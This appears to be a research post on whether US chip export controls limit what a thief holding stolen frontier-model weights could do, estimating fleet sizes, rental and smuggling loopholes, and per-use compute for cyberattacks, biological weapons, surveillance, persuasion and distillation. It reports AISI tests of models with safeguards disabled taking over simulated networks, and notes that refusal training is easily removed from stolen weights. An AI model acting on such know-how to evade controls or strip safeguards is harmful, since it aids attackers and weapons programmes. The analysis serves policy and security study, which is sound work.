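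A government would instead use small models, some of them running on a chip in the camera, to detect faces and vehicles, since a stolen frontier model adds little to that. The frontier model would be more useful for the few images that the small models flag as unusual. If they flagged one in 10,000, it would need about 2,400 H100s. Combining models this way lets a state easily do what the controls would otherwise make impossible. The same would be true of intercepted messages or satellite images, to the extent that a filter that takes little compute can find the ones worth examining. The filter fails when the interesting cases look just like the rest, as with careful conspirators who write in ordinary language, and the number of chips needed then depends on the total volume again.

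Corvino's estimate for surveillance, military-related and industrial AI together is 45,000 H100-equivalents. He is least confident in this number, because there is almost no public evidence of how militaries use AI.

### The critics' case

Ritwik Gupta and Andrew Reddie, of the University of California, Berkeley, argue more broadly that chip controls aim at the wrong thing. The earlier of their two papers, *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024), examines what Chinese companies can do with the chips they are allowed to buy. It studies Hunyuan-Large, a language model that the Chinese company Tencent released in November 2024 and that matched or beat comparable open models on several tests. Tencent said it had trained the model on H20s, which it could lawfully buy. The published training code was consistent with this, because it relied on a software library for Nvidia chips and on fast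 links between chips that Nvidia enables only on data-centre products.

Tencent got good results from the weaker chip with methods that were already public. Its model uses only part of its weights for each token. The training software stores numbers in 16 bits where it can, and it splits the model and its training records over many chips so no chip runs out of memory. Gupta and colleagues conclude that better software will keep eroding any limit on single-chip performance, and that Nvidia will keep designing products just below the limit. They would rather the government identify harmful uses, then train models for those uses on restricted hardware to learn what a rival could achieve.

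They give good evidence that a company can train a competitive model on permitted chips, but they may overstate how little Tencent gave up. They put the H20 at three quarters of the H100's performance, while Zakaria's conversion puts it at about 15 percent of the H100's arithmetic performance, so Tencent would have needed six or seven H20s to replace each H100. A model's quality is also weak evidence of how many copies an economy or an army needs. The relevant lesson for the deployment-scale argument is that China had more chips suitable for inference than the rules were supposed to allow, which raises N1 but doesn't flatten any of the curves.

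Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, challenge premise 3 more directly on military effects. The "mirage" is the belief that an AI system's danger depends mainly on how much computing power went into building it. They give two examples of dangerous systems that needed little computing power. The first is the Ukrainian military's use of models with only millions of weights, about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on Nvidia Jetson Orin chips about fourteen times less powerful than an H200. The second is Zhousidun, a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find radar and missile components in images of American and allied destroyers. Such a model could help select where a missile hits a ship, and it would run on modest hardware.

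Gupta and Reddie also argue that American officials never defined the "weaponization" of AI that the controls should prevent, so nothing stopped them from relaxing the limits when commercial priorities changed, as they did when they approved H200 exports in December 2025. Gupta and Reddie propose defining weaponization by the harm that an actor intends or a system can demonstrably cause, and testing for that harm.

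Their examples show that some important military uses rely on small, specialised models, and that chip controls do little to restrict these. But they also show that stealing weights matters less for such uses. A drone that recognises tanks using a model with a few million weights gains nothing from a stolen model with a trillion. Ukraine built its systems without stealing a large model, and China could do the same. The examples are therefore evidence against the claim that chip controls restrain a modern army in general, but they hardly weaken the narrower claim that the controls limit what an army can do with a stolen frontier model.

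A large model could still help build the small ones. It could label training images, write control software or generate simulated battles. Most of these jobs can be divided and done slowly, so a few copies would be enough unless a war made the work urgent. The controls would then affect how quickly a new generation of drones appears, but not how many drones can fly, because each carries its own small chip.

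Evidence of what the People's Liberation Army (PLA) buys could help settle how much its work depends on large fleets. Feith cites a Reuters report that two Chinese universities close to the PLA were among the buyers of restricted Nvidia servers from the American company Super Micro. Those purchases suggest that military-related researchers wanted the best American chips, whatever they could have bought at home. They do not show whether the work was large-scale inference, weapons simulation or ordinary academic research.

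Small military orders would also be hard to interpret. The PLA might place them because it mainly used specialised models, or because it ran its largest models in the data centres of Chinese technology companies and bought only what it needed for its own bases. Procurement records from before language models became useful are even weaker evidence of what an army would do with a stolen frontier model.

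### Huawei's output

If Huawei could make enough chips, American export controls would no longer limit how many copies a thief could run. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) takes this possibility seriously. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about domestic chip production had eased, and that a network of more than 2,000 companies was working towards 70 percent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. CSIS judged that the controls could at best slow Huawei down. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips have begun to run popular models, and running models is the use that matters most to someone who has stolen weights.

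Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, says China already has enough computing power for frontier AI. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* quotes his claim that China makes 60 percent of the world's "mainstream chips" and could combine more of them because it has plenty of energy. The article responds that this figure would have to include the chips in cars and washing machines, which are useless for running large models. It puts Huawei's output of its leading 910C chip at 300,000 to 600,000 in 2026, with much of that dependent on a stockpile of parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made before the controls tightened. Huang also has a commercial interest in the argument.

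Huang is right that one can combine weaker chips, but a guest on ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* said that quality times quantity is what counts. Huawei is far behind on that measure, and the gap is growing. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* very generously assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, Huawei would produce about 5 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 percent in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Feith cites IFP's estimate that Huawei will produce 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2026.

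The causes are mostly in manufacturing. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites a September 2026 estimate that only 26 percent of the chips from the most relevant production process at SMIC, China's main chip manufacturer, are usable, compared with 90 percent at TSMC. High-bandwidth memory is also scarce. Heffernan still expects energy to decide the contest, because China is adding power stations much faster than the United States and can run many inefficient chips. This argument would be strong if Huawei had enough chips, but by his own estimate, those it has made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026.

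Lin quotes two analysts who take a middle position. Paul Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan expects the gap with the United States to widen at first, but he expects Chinese developers to become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions in the long run. Someone who stole model weights could benefit earlier than an ordinary developer, because inference is less demanding than training.

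Measuring Chinese output as a percentage of American output makes sense if the two countries' companies are competing to sell AI services to the world or to develop the next model, but it is misleading for a military use of a fixed size. IFP estimates that Huawei will produce the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300s in 2026. If a B300 is about as powerful as two and a half H100s, which is Zakaria's figure for the slightly older B200, Huawei's production for the year could run between 10,000 and 25,000 copies of the stolen model. That is very few for an economy of China's size, but the 100,000 heavy users in the staff-work example would need only about 325.

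## How small a fleet escapes the controls?

A Chinese ministry could take chips from Huawei or the country's technology companies. A start-up, a university laboratory or a criminal group usually can't, so it has to rent chips abroad, buy them under a licence or smuggle them. The largest fleet that can escape the controls depends on the route.

### Renting abroad

Under the remote-access rule of November 2026, an exporter needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP", the TPP of all the chips added together. The rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. According to National Law Review, 758 H100s or 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s exceed the threshold, so the largest H100 fleet below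 it is 757 chips.

Neither the press release nor the opening summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains why BIS chose 12 million. The summary refers to "significant volumes of compute" and to hindering the training of advanced models. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant", though BIS seems to treat anything above the threshold as significant. If training was the main concern, BIS set the threshold well below the size of a frontier training cluster, since DeepSeek reported using 2,048 H800s and ChinaTalk counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips when it models frontier training. ChinaTalk calls the permitted amount "a very small cluster's worth" and thinks the threshold is low enough to cover large inference deployments too, but small ones still fall below it.

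A company can't count on being able to use 757 chips, however. BIS appears to add up the access of all covered customers at a data centre, so two Chinese companies that rent 400 H100s each would together put the centre over the threshold. An older control, from 2023, also applies to chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. Holland & Knight quote BIS's view that this has always included any data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half the computing power. On that reading, the controls already cover a Chinese company that rents all of a 100-chip data centre. To use 757 H100s without a licence, a Chinese company would need a data centre with at least 1,514 of them and no other Chinese customers.

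The rule counts linked data centres as one. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole, even if the link is only digital. This implies that unlinked centres count separately, so a company could rent 757 H100s at each of ten unlinked centres, or 7,570 in all.

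This gap helps someone with stolen weights more than it helps a developer, because inference is easier to spread over many sites than training is. The thief could give each site its own share of the work and collect the results, though automatically routing requests to whichever site was free might make the sites "linked". The thief would also have to copy the stolen weights to ten sites, each run by a different operator who now has a legal reason to ask who their customers are.

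Other features of the rule change the size of the gap:

- The rule does not cover data centres in the United States. ChinaTalk gives the example of a Chinese company renting in Virginia, and expects BIS to deal with it. A thief might hesitate to run a stolen American model within reach of an American search warrant.
- Data centres that serve only commercial recommender systems need no licence, whatever their size, if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. The exemption excludes systems that generate new content, so running a stolen language model there would be a violation, but somebody would have to notice. ChinaTalk says that how to interpret and verify the wording is entirely up to BIS.
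- Chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence in any quantity, unless the recipient is American-owned and the supplier reports the shipments.
- A front company elsewhere is not a lawful way round. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that the rule also applies when a customer uses the rented computing power to train or supply models for a covered company.

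Crossing the threshold only means that someone must apply for a licence. BIS reviews applications case by case and, according to ChinaTalk, expects about a hundred more a year. The rule may also be open to challenge. WilmerHale point out that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, and Congress has not passed that bill. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's claims about earlier data-centre deals contestable.

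The threshold does not apply to a customer with no connection to an embargoed country. A criminal group in Western Europe could rent two dozen H100s much as a start-up does, subject to any identity and payment checks the provider makes.

### Buying under a licence

An exporter needs a licence to send even one H100 directly to China, because the rules for such exports contain no allowance like the one for renting. BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a Chinese company cannot avoid this requirement by having a foreign subsidiary buy the chips.

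The AI Diffusion Rule had an exception for small orders that would have let a customer receive up to 26,900,000 TPP a year without an individual licence. The White House described this as roughly 1,700 advanced chips. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) lists the rule's three groups of countries, with China in the "no access" group. The exception therefore mattered for stolen weights only because a middleman in another country could have ordered 1,700 chips and passed them on to China. BIS never enforced the rule and has now removed the exception.

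The newer threshold is less than half as high, but the two limits apply to different things. The old exception limited how much hardware a customer could receive in a year, so a customer could have accumulated 3,400 chips in two years. The new threshold limits how much computing power covered companies can use at any one time, so their allowance does not grow from year to year.

The January 2026 rule on chips in the H200 class caps exports to China at half the US volume. If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the US, China could receive 500,000, about 660 times as many as the remote-access threshold allows at one site. The cap can limit China's total, but whether a particular buyer stays below a few hundred chips depends on how BIS handles each application.

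| Route | Quantity in the rules | In H100s | What happens to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renting abroad, November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP at one data centre or several linked ones | 757 | Supplier needs a licence above this |
| Renting abroad, 2023 control as BIS reads it | Half of a data centre's computing power | No fixed number | Supplier needs a licence above this |
| Small orders, AI Diffusion Rule | 26.9 million TPP per customer a year | About 1,700 | Excluded; BIS has removed the exception |
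| H200-class chips, January 2026 rule | Half of the product's US volume | No fixed number | Supplier needs a licence for any quantity |
| Direct purchase of an H100 | None | 0 | Supplier needs a licence for any quantity |

### How many copies 757 chips can run

Developers do not publish the sizes of the leading closed models, so a large open-weight model must serve as a stand-in. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, reportedly has 2.8 trillion weights, and a stolen frontier model might be about as big.

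The number of chips per copy depends on how many bits the software uses to store each weight. The weights fill 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Using 4 bits may reduce the model's quality, though the loss tends to be smaller if the developer trained the model with 4-bit storage in mind. A 4-bit copy would need at least 18 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, but that number would leave hardly any memory for requests in progress.

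H100s usually come in servers of eight. Three servers, or 24 chips, have 1.92 terabytes of memory. If the model's weights are stored at 4 bits each, that leaves about half a terabyte for processing requests. At 8 bits, five servers leave 0.4 terabytes. A thief who wanted to process very long documents, or to serve many requests at once, would need more memory.

| Storage per weight | H100s per copy | Copies on 757 H100s | H200s per copy | Copies on 757 H200s |
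|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits | 24 | 31 | 16 | 47 |
| 8 bits | 40 | 18 | 24 | 31 |

These figures apply if every chip works, the servers have fast connections between them, and the thief has software to split the model across several servers. Spare parts and breakdowns would reduce the figures a little.

The H200 columns show a weakness in BIS's use of TPP, which measures arithmetic speed, although the number of model copies a fleet can hold depends on memory. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so 757 of either are just below the threshold, but the H200 has more memory, at 141 gigabytes. That lets the fleet hold about 50% more copies of a large model at 4 bits, and the increase is larger at 8 bits. Total output doesn't rise in the same proportion, because the copies share the same total arithmetic capacity, but the extra copies help if memory is limiting the fleet.

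Even the smaller copy counts affect how much the controls are worth in the simple model. The hypothetical operation that gained nothing from running more than 20 copies would fit within the threshold at 4 bits, with room for 11 more. At 8 bits on H100s it would fall two copies short, which would make little difference. But the 500-copy fleet from the earlier examples would need 12,000 H100s at 24 chips a copy, about sixteen times what the threshold allows at one site.

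A thief can make up for some of that by running the copies for longer. With 31 copies, the job of 10,000 copy-days would take about 323 days. A thief who rented the full amount, enough for 31 copies, at each of three unlinked sites could finish it in about 108 days.

### Smuggling

Smuggling has no legal threshold, so a buyer is limited only by how many chips they can find and pay for. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide partly because the analysts had to infer the total from press reports and other indirect evidence.

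The width of that range matters much less for small fleets than for questions about China's total computing power, where it is a serious problem. Even the low end of 10,000 chips is 13 times the 757 that the remote-access rule allows at one site. If all 10,000 were H100s, they could run about 416 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3 at 4 bits. The median is 185 times that limit, and enforcement that stopped 99 percent of the median flow would still let 1,400 chips through each year.

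Newer cases suggest that the channels remained large. ChinaTalk reports that the Commerce and Justice Departments have confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed, a company that reportedly bought at least $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. The investigation does not establish how many of those chips, if any, Chinese companies obtained or used unlawfully. But at an assumed $50,000 per chip, including its share of the server, one percent of $7.5 billion would buy 1,500 chips. At that price, a fleet of 757 chips would cost about $38 million, and the 24 chips running a single copy of the model would cost $1.2 million. A smuggler's mark-up would raise these costs, but a state or a large company could easily pay it.

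Some thieves may still be unable to get a fleet. Most smuggled chips presumably go to companies with regular suppliers, and a group without such contacts might get cheated or caught. It would also need a building with enough power, and engineers who can keep the servers running without help from Nvidia. These obstacles matter more at 757 chips than at 24, which fit in three servers. Export controls can raise the price of three servers and the risk of buying them, but they probably could not make three servers unobtainable in a country that receives even 10,000 smuggled chips a year.

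### What the same fleet can do later

A fleet of fixed size becomes more productive as people learn to use chips better. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown described the general pattern for training in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023). As chips get cheaper and training methods improve, more people can afford to train a model of a given ability, which they called the access effect. The developers with the most computing power benefit from the same improvements and can train a more capable model, which they called the performance effect. The leader can thus stay ahead while once-rare abilities spread to everyone else.

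Inference prices have also fallen quickly in recent years. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price of reaching a given score on various tests had fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50. Those figures follow the cheapest model on the market that reaches the score, which changes over time. A thief who keeps running one stolen model on the same chips benefits mainly from the part of the fall that comes from better serving software.

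Better software can group requests more efficiently or store the working memory in fewer bits. Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights is also a software gain, and in the Kimi K3 example it raises the number of copies from 18 to 31 with the same number of chips.

TPP does not reflect these gains, and it also only partly reflects a gain in hardware. TPP multiplies operations per second by their bit length, so a chip that does 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second has the same TPP, 36,000, as one that does 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations. A thief whose chips can calculate directly in 4 bits, as the B200 can but the H100 can't, could therefore get up to twice as many operations from the same TPP allowance.

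Suppose, for illustration, that software makes each chip three times as productive every year. After two years, 757 H100s would do as much work as about 6,800 do now. To keep the permitted output constant, BIS would have to cut the threshold to the equivalent of 84 H100s after two years and 28 after three. It would then be trying to police clusters of four servers, barely more than one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 needs.

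Longer reasoning works against this. For a fleet of F chips that each produce s tokens an hour, on tasks that take L tokens each, the number of tasks finished in a day is

24 × F × s / L

A fleet of 757 chips produces about 14.5 billion tokens a day at Corvino's rate of 0.8 million tokens per H100-hour, though that rate may be too high or too low for a model of this size. That is enough for 14.5 million answers of 1,000 tokens each, 145,000 reasoning-model answers of 100,000 tokens each, or about 1,450 long AI agent tasks of 10 million tokens each. With software improving threefold a year, it would take a little over four years to offset a hundredfold increase in tokens per task.

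Yet a thief doesn't have to use the longer reasoning. If a model could do a harmful task with 1,000 tokens on the day of the theft, it can still do so after others start using 100,000 on harder tasks, and better software will have reduced the computation the old task needs. Longer reasoning limits a small fleet mostly when the thief wants the best performance available or has to keep up with a defender who uses more inference. Where a fixed level of ability is enough, the number of chips needed keeps falling until it reaches the minimum for running one copy.

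## Which harmful uses work with only a few copies?

Identifying small-fleet uses requires estimating where each candidate's value saturates, meaning the point where more copies add little, as well as what else limits it and how good the evidence is. Saturation is easiest to estimate in tokens, because evaluators often publish how many a task used. At Corvino's rate, one copy of a model the size of Kimi K3 on 24 H100s processes about 460 million tokens a day, compared with 14.5 billion for the 757 H100s that fit under BIS's rental threshold. These rates could easily be off by several times, so only large differences between uses are meaningful.

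### Breaking into one network

Cyber operations offer the best evidence, because researchers can let a model attack a simulated network and record how many tokens it uses. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built one called The Last Ones. A full attack takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had just announced, became the first model to complete the attack. It took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview later succeeded in 6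 of 10 attempts, and in 3 of 10 on a second network that no model had solved before.

One copy on 24 H100s could process the tokens for four or five such attempts a day. If each attempt has a 3 in 10 chance of success, ten independent attempts give a 97 percent chance of at least one success and take that copy a little over two days. If each has a 6 in 10 chance, three attempts give a 94 percent chance. An attack on one weakly defended network therefore needs only about one copy, or a few if the thief is in a hurry, and more copies add little.

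A real attacker can't count on ten independent attempts, because the first failure may alert the target. In AISI's test, the model had access to the network from the start, faced no active defenders and received no penalty for setting off alarms.

Using more tokens on each attempt raises the success rate, with diminishing returns. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that AISI and the security company Irregular found success rates on cyber tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the token budget rose from 10 million to 50 million.

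For the strongest models, the curve may flatten earlier on some targets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that the newer version of Mythos Preview had almost stopped improving on The Last Ones by 100 million tokens, when it was completing a high average number of steps but not all 32. On shorter cyber tasks, all ten models tested were still improving at 50 million. The Mythos Preview result rests on five attempts at a single network, and AISI had expected recent models to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so that figure may not be the saturation point.

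In December 2026, AISI published results from a harder network, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

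So the newer model needed fewer tokens for the harder network than AISI had budgeted for the easier one eight months before. At the median pace, a run uses about 4.7 million tokens an hour, so a 24-chip copy could keep four runs going at once. The failures of GPT-5.6 Sol also suggest that a model's capability matters more here than the number of copies, and that a thief with a thousand copies of the weaker model might well have failed where one copy of the stronger model succeeded.

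Zero Energy is still less protected than a defended company. The main differences, according to Help Net Security, are that nobody was responding to incidents, although the machines had automated protection, and that a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* (2026) reports that Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British agency for cyber defence, said the results are not evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But AISI thinks its tests understate what the models can do, and calls the findings "a floor, not a ceiling" in a quote published in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

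AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against helping with cyberattacks, so the test resembles use of a stolen model more than ordinary use of a commercial one. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* notes that people who have a model's weights can often easily undo its training to refuse harmful requests.

### Searching for flaws and attacking many targets

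An attacker can also use a model to search widely used software for unknown flaws. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports what some of Anthropic's own searches cost. About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that would let an outsider crash the machine. The run that found it cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. Several hundred runs on FFmpeg, a video-processing library, cost roughly $10,000.

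Anthropic did not say how many tokens the $20,000 bought, so the chip time is uncertain. Crosley's *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work* gives Mythos Preview's list price for output as $125 per million tokens, at which $20,000 buys 160 million. AISI puts a 100-million-token run on Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, or 85 cents per million, presumably because most of those tokens were text that the model had already read and the developer charged little to process again. At that price, $20,000 buys about 23.5 billion. One 24-chip copy would therefore take between eight hours and 51 days to repeat the OpenBSD search, and a fleet of 757 chips would take at most 39 hours.

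The same price difference explains a much higher estimate of the cost of AISI's tests. The writer Drew Breunig put each Mythos attempt on The Last Ones at $12,500. Crosley points out that this is an upper limit, because Breunig priced every token at the output rate.

An attacker needs only a few flaws that work against the chosen target, plus some spares for when defenders fix them, so further searching adds little long before the flaws run out. Anthropic reports that the first partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain important software, found more than ten thousand serious flaws in a month. Extra runs can also fail to overcome a limit in the model's ability. Carlini and colleagues used Mythos Preview to scan the Linux kernel several thousand times and found flaws that an outsider could trigger. The model could not turn any of them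 into a working remote attack, although it did succeed with attacks by someone who already had an account on the machine.

Breunig, cited in Willison (2026), draws a different conclusion from AISI's results. If a model keeps finding flaws as long as someone pays for more tokens, defenders have to spend more on finding them than attackers do. A rich software company could outspend a thief with a small fleet, but the thief can choose the target, and many organisations will not have paid for a search at all.

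Attacking more networks takes more computing power when the model has to plan each intrusion separately. At 100 million tokens per attempt, attacking 10,000 organisations takes a trillion tokens, or 69 days on 757 H100s. If defenders fix the relevant flaw within a week, that fleet could attack only about 1,000 networks before the fix, while 100,000 H100s could attack 134,000. Export controls would then prevent most of the damage. They would prevent much less if the same attack worked unchanged on every victim, because ordinary software could repeat it without running the model again. So a small fleet could cause widespread harm through one flaw in a common product, but probably not through thousands of separately planned intrusions.

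Attackers also need people to use the access they gain, for instance to sort stolen files or collect ransoms. Evidence from real attacks does not yet show how much this limits them. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, though victims may have become better at recognising AI's part in an attack. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) predicts that AI will increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors more than it will change their goals. Neither source gives the number of copies the attackers ran.

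Some of those attackers may have used free models. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The advantage from stealing a closed model may therefore last only a few months, but that is long enough for an operation that takes days.

### Biological weapons

A few copies could matter most for biological weapons, since one successful attack might kill a great many people. It is much less clear whether a model would help enough to make such an attack likely. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest randomised trial they know of on this question. They gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps of producing a virus, using a harmless one. Half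 had only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The AI group did somewhat better on parts of the work. For example, 69 percent succeeded at keeping cells alive and growing, compared with 55 percent of the group without AI, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

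Chip supply did not come close to limiting the participants. The heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens in the whole study. If all 77 people had used that much, they would have needed about 108 million tokens, roughly what AISI allowed for one attempt on The Last Ones. A single 24-chip copy could supply that in under six hours. People who used the models more did no better at growing cells, so there is no sign that more tokens would have helped.

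Lack of skill was the participants' main obstacle. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual work is easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. The models also made mistakes, which novices have trouble noticing. A group planning an attack would also have to obtain an equipped laboratory and materials, which the researchers provided in the trial.

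The 5.2 and 6.6 percent figures are only weakly reassuring. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The models are also more than a year old, and cyber results show how much can change in that time. Hong and colleagues warn against using the study as an estimate of the worst case. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist would be better at asking the right questions and rejecting wrong answers.

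The trial therefore gives reason to doubt how much a model of that generation adds, but it doesn't suggest that chip controls would help. Even if later models help a great deal, providing that help will probably still take few copies. At the heaviest user's rate, one copy could advise more than 12,000 people a day. If useful help took a thousand times as many tokens, one copy could still advise a dozen people a day.

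### Expert weapons design and targeted intelligence

A state weapons laboratory has the trained staff that the novices lacked. If it employs 500 scientists who each use a million tokens a day, it needs about 26 H100s, or slightly more than one copy. More copies could explore more designs, but the laboratory would soon be waiting for simulations, materials and physical tests. Chip controls may slow the simulations, which can also use advanced chips, but they would do so whether or not the state had stolen a model. There is little public evidence on how much a general model adds to such work, so it is more certain that the laboratory needs few copies than that it would benefit much from them.

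The material a service has collected on its target also limits how much computing targeted intelligence can use. One copy could read an archive of a million pages, at 500 tokens a page, in about a day. A second reading with different questions would take another day. After that, the service needs new material, or analysts who can check the findings and act on them. This estimate is not based on records of what intelligence services do, but the limit would hold even if the real work took a hundred times as many tokens, because 757 chips could finish it in three and a half days.

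### Uses that look small but grow with volume

Surveillance needs only a few copies of a model when it has few targets. At a million tokens per person per day, a security service could follow the messages of 1,000 people on about 52 H100s. Following a million people that closely would take about 52,000, unless small models filtered the messages first. Export controls therefore affect a state that wants to read everyone's messages in depth far more than one that already knows whom to watch.

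Mass persuasion is similar. One copy can write a speech or a false news story for millions of readers, so additional copies add little to broadcast propaganda. Personal conversations require more computing power. If each uses 10,000 tokens, 757 H100s can hold about 1.45 million a day. Ten conversations with each of 100 million voters within a month would take about 17,400 H100s. But a close election may be decided by far fewer people. If the thief somehow knew which 100,000 voters were undecided, 757 H100s could hold ten conversations with each of them in under a day.

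These figures show only how many conversations the chips allow, not how many people those conversations persuade. The thief would also need accounts that platforms do not remove and voters who are willing to talk to strangers. A free model may already be persuasive enough, in which case neither the theft nor preventing it would make much difference.

Automated AI research also depends on scale, because testing ideas takes many chips, but one part of the work may need far fewer. A few copies of the model could rewrite the software that runs it on Huawei chips and test the changes on a few servers. Any improvement would then apply to the thief's whole fleet, which could increase the number of copies available for every other use.

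### Distilling the stolen model

Distilling a stolen model into a student model is an intermediate case. A small fleet may be enough to do it, and the student reduces the computing power needed for larger uses. A company that distils a model through a paid account often sees only the model's finished text. A thief can also record the probability the model assigns to each possible next token, which is more informative for training the student.

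Suppose that the student only has to be good at one kind of work, and that a million answers of 10,000 tokens each are enough. One 24-chip copy would generate these 10 billion tokens in about 22 days, and 757 chips would do it in 17 hours. The student could start as a free model with 30 billion weights. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token:

6 × 30 billion × 10 billion = 1.8 × 10²¹ operations

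If each H100 achieves 40 percent of its 990 trillion operations a second, 24 of them finish the training in a little over two days.

At 8 bits per weight, the student takes up 30 gigabytes, so it fits on one H100. The thief could run 757 copies of it on the fleet that held 31 copies of the stolen model. Each copy would also do less arithmetic per token, so output could increase by a larger factor than the number of copies.

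Training a student to match the teacher on every kind of task takes much more compute than teaching it one skill. For a student with 300 billion weights and a trillion tokens of answers, 757 H100s would take about 69 days to generate the answers and about as long again to train the student. The total is four and a half months if no run fails, which is most of the lead that a Chinese thief could expect from a new American model. A thief with several thousand chips could finish in weeks. The controls therefore matter a good deal for general distillation, but hardly at all for distilling one narrow skill.

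How much ability the student would lose is uncertain. AISI's tests of a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, are only suggestive because they didn't compare a teacher with its student. V4-Pro performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks, and on the tasks that both always solved, it cost $0.28 per task against $12.50 for Opus. But it did worse than the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones, which requires a long series of dependent steps. If distilled models have the same weakness, they would be more useful for sorting messages or holding conversations than for attacking a network without help.

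The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, links the rise of "adversarial distillation" to the risk that AI poses to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. A stolen model would add to that risk, especially if the thief distilled it into a smaller student model and shared the student. People who could not get the 24 H100s needed to run the stolen model might be able to get the one needed to run the student, and their use would not take up any of the thief's chips.

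### The uses compared

The copy counts below are rough estimates that assume each copy of the stolen model runs on 24 H100s. The last column covers the evidence for the saturation point, not the evidence for how much harm the use would do.

| Use | Likely saturation | Other limits | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion into one network | One to a few copies | Alert defenders, the model's ability | Good for simulated networks, weak for defended ones |
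| Search for a few usable flaws | One to a few dozen copies, depending on the deadline | Defenders' fixes, the model's ability | Fairly good: Anthropic's own costs, but no token counts |
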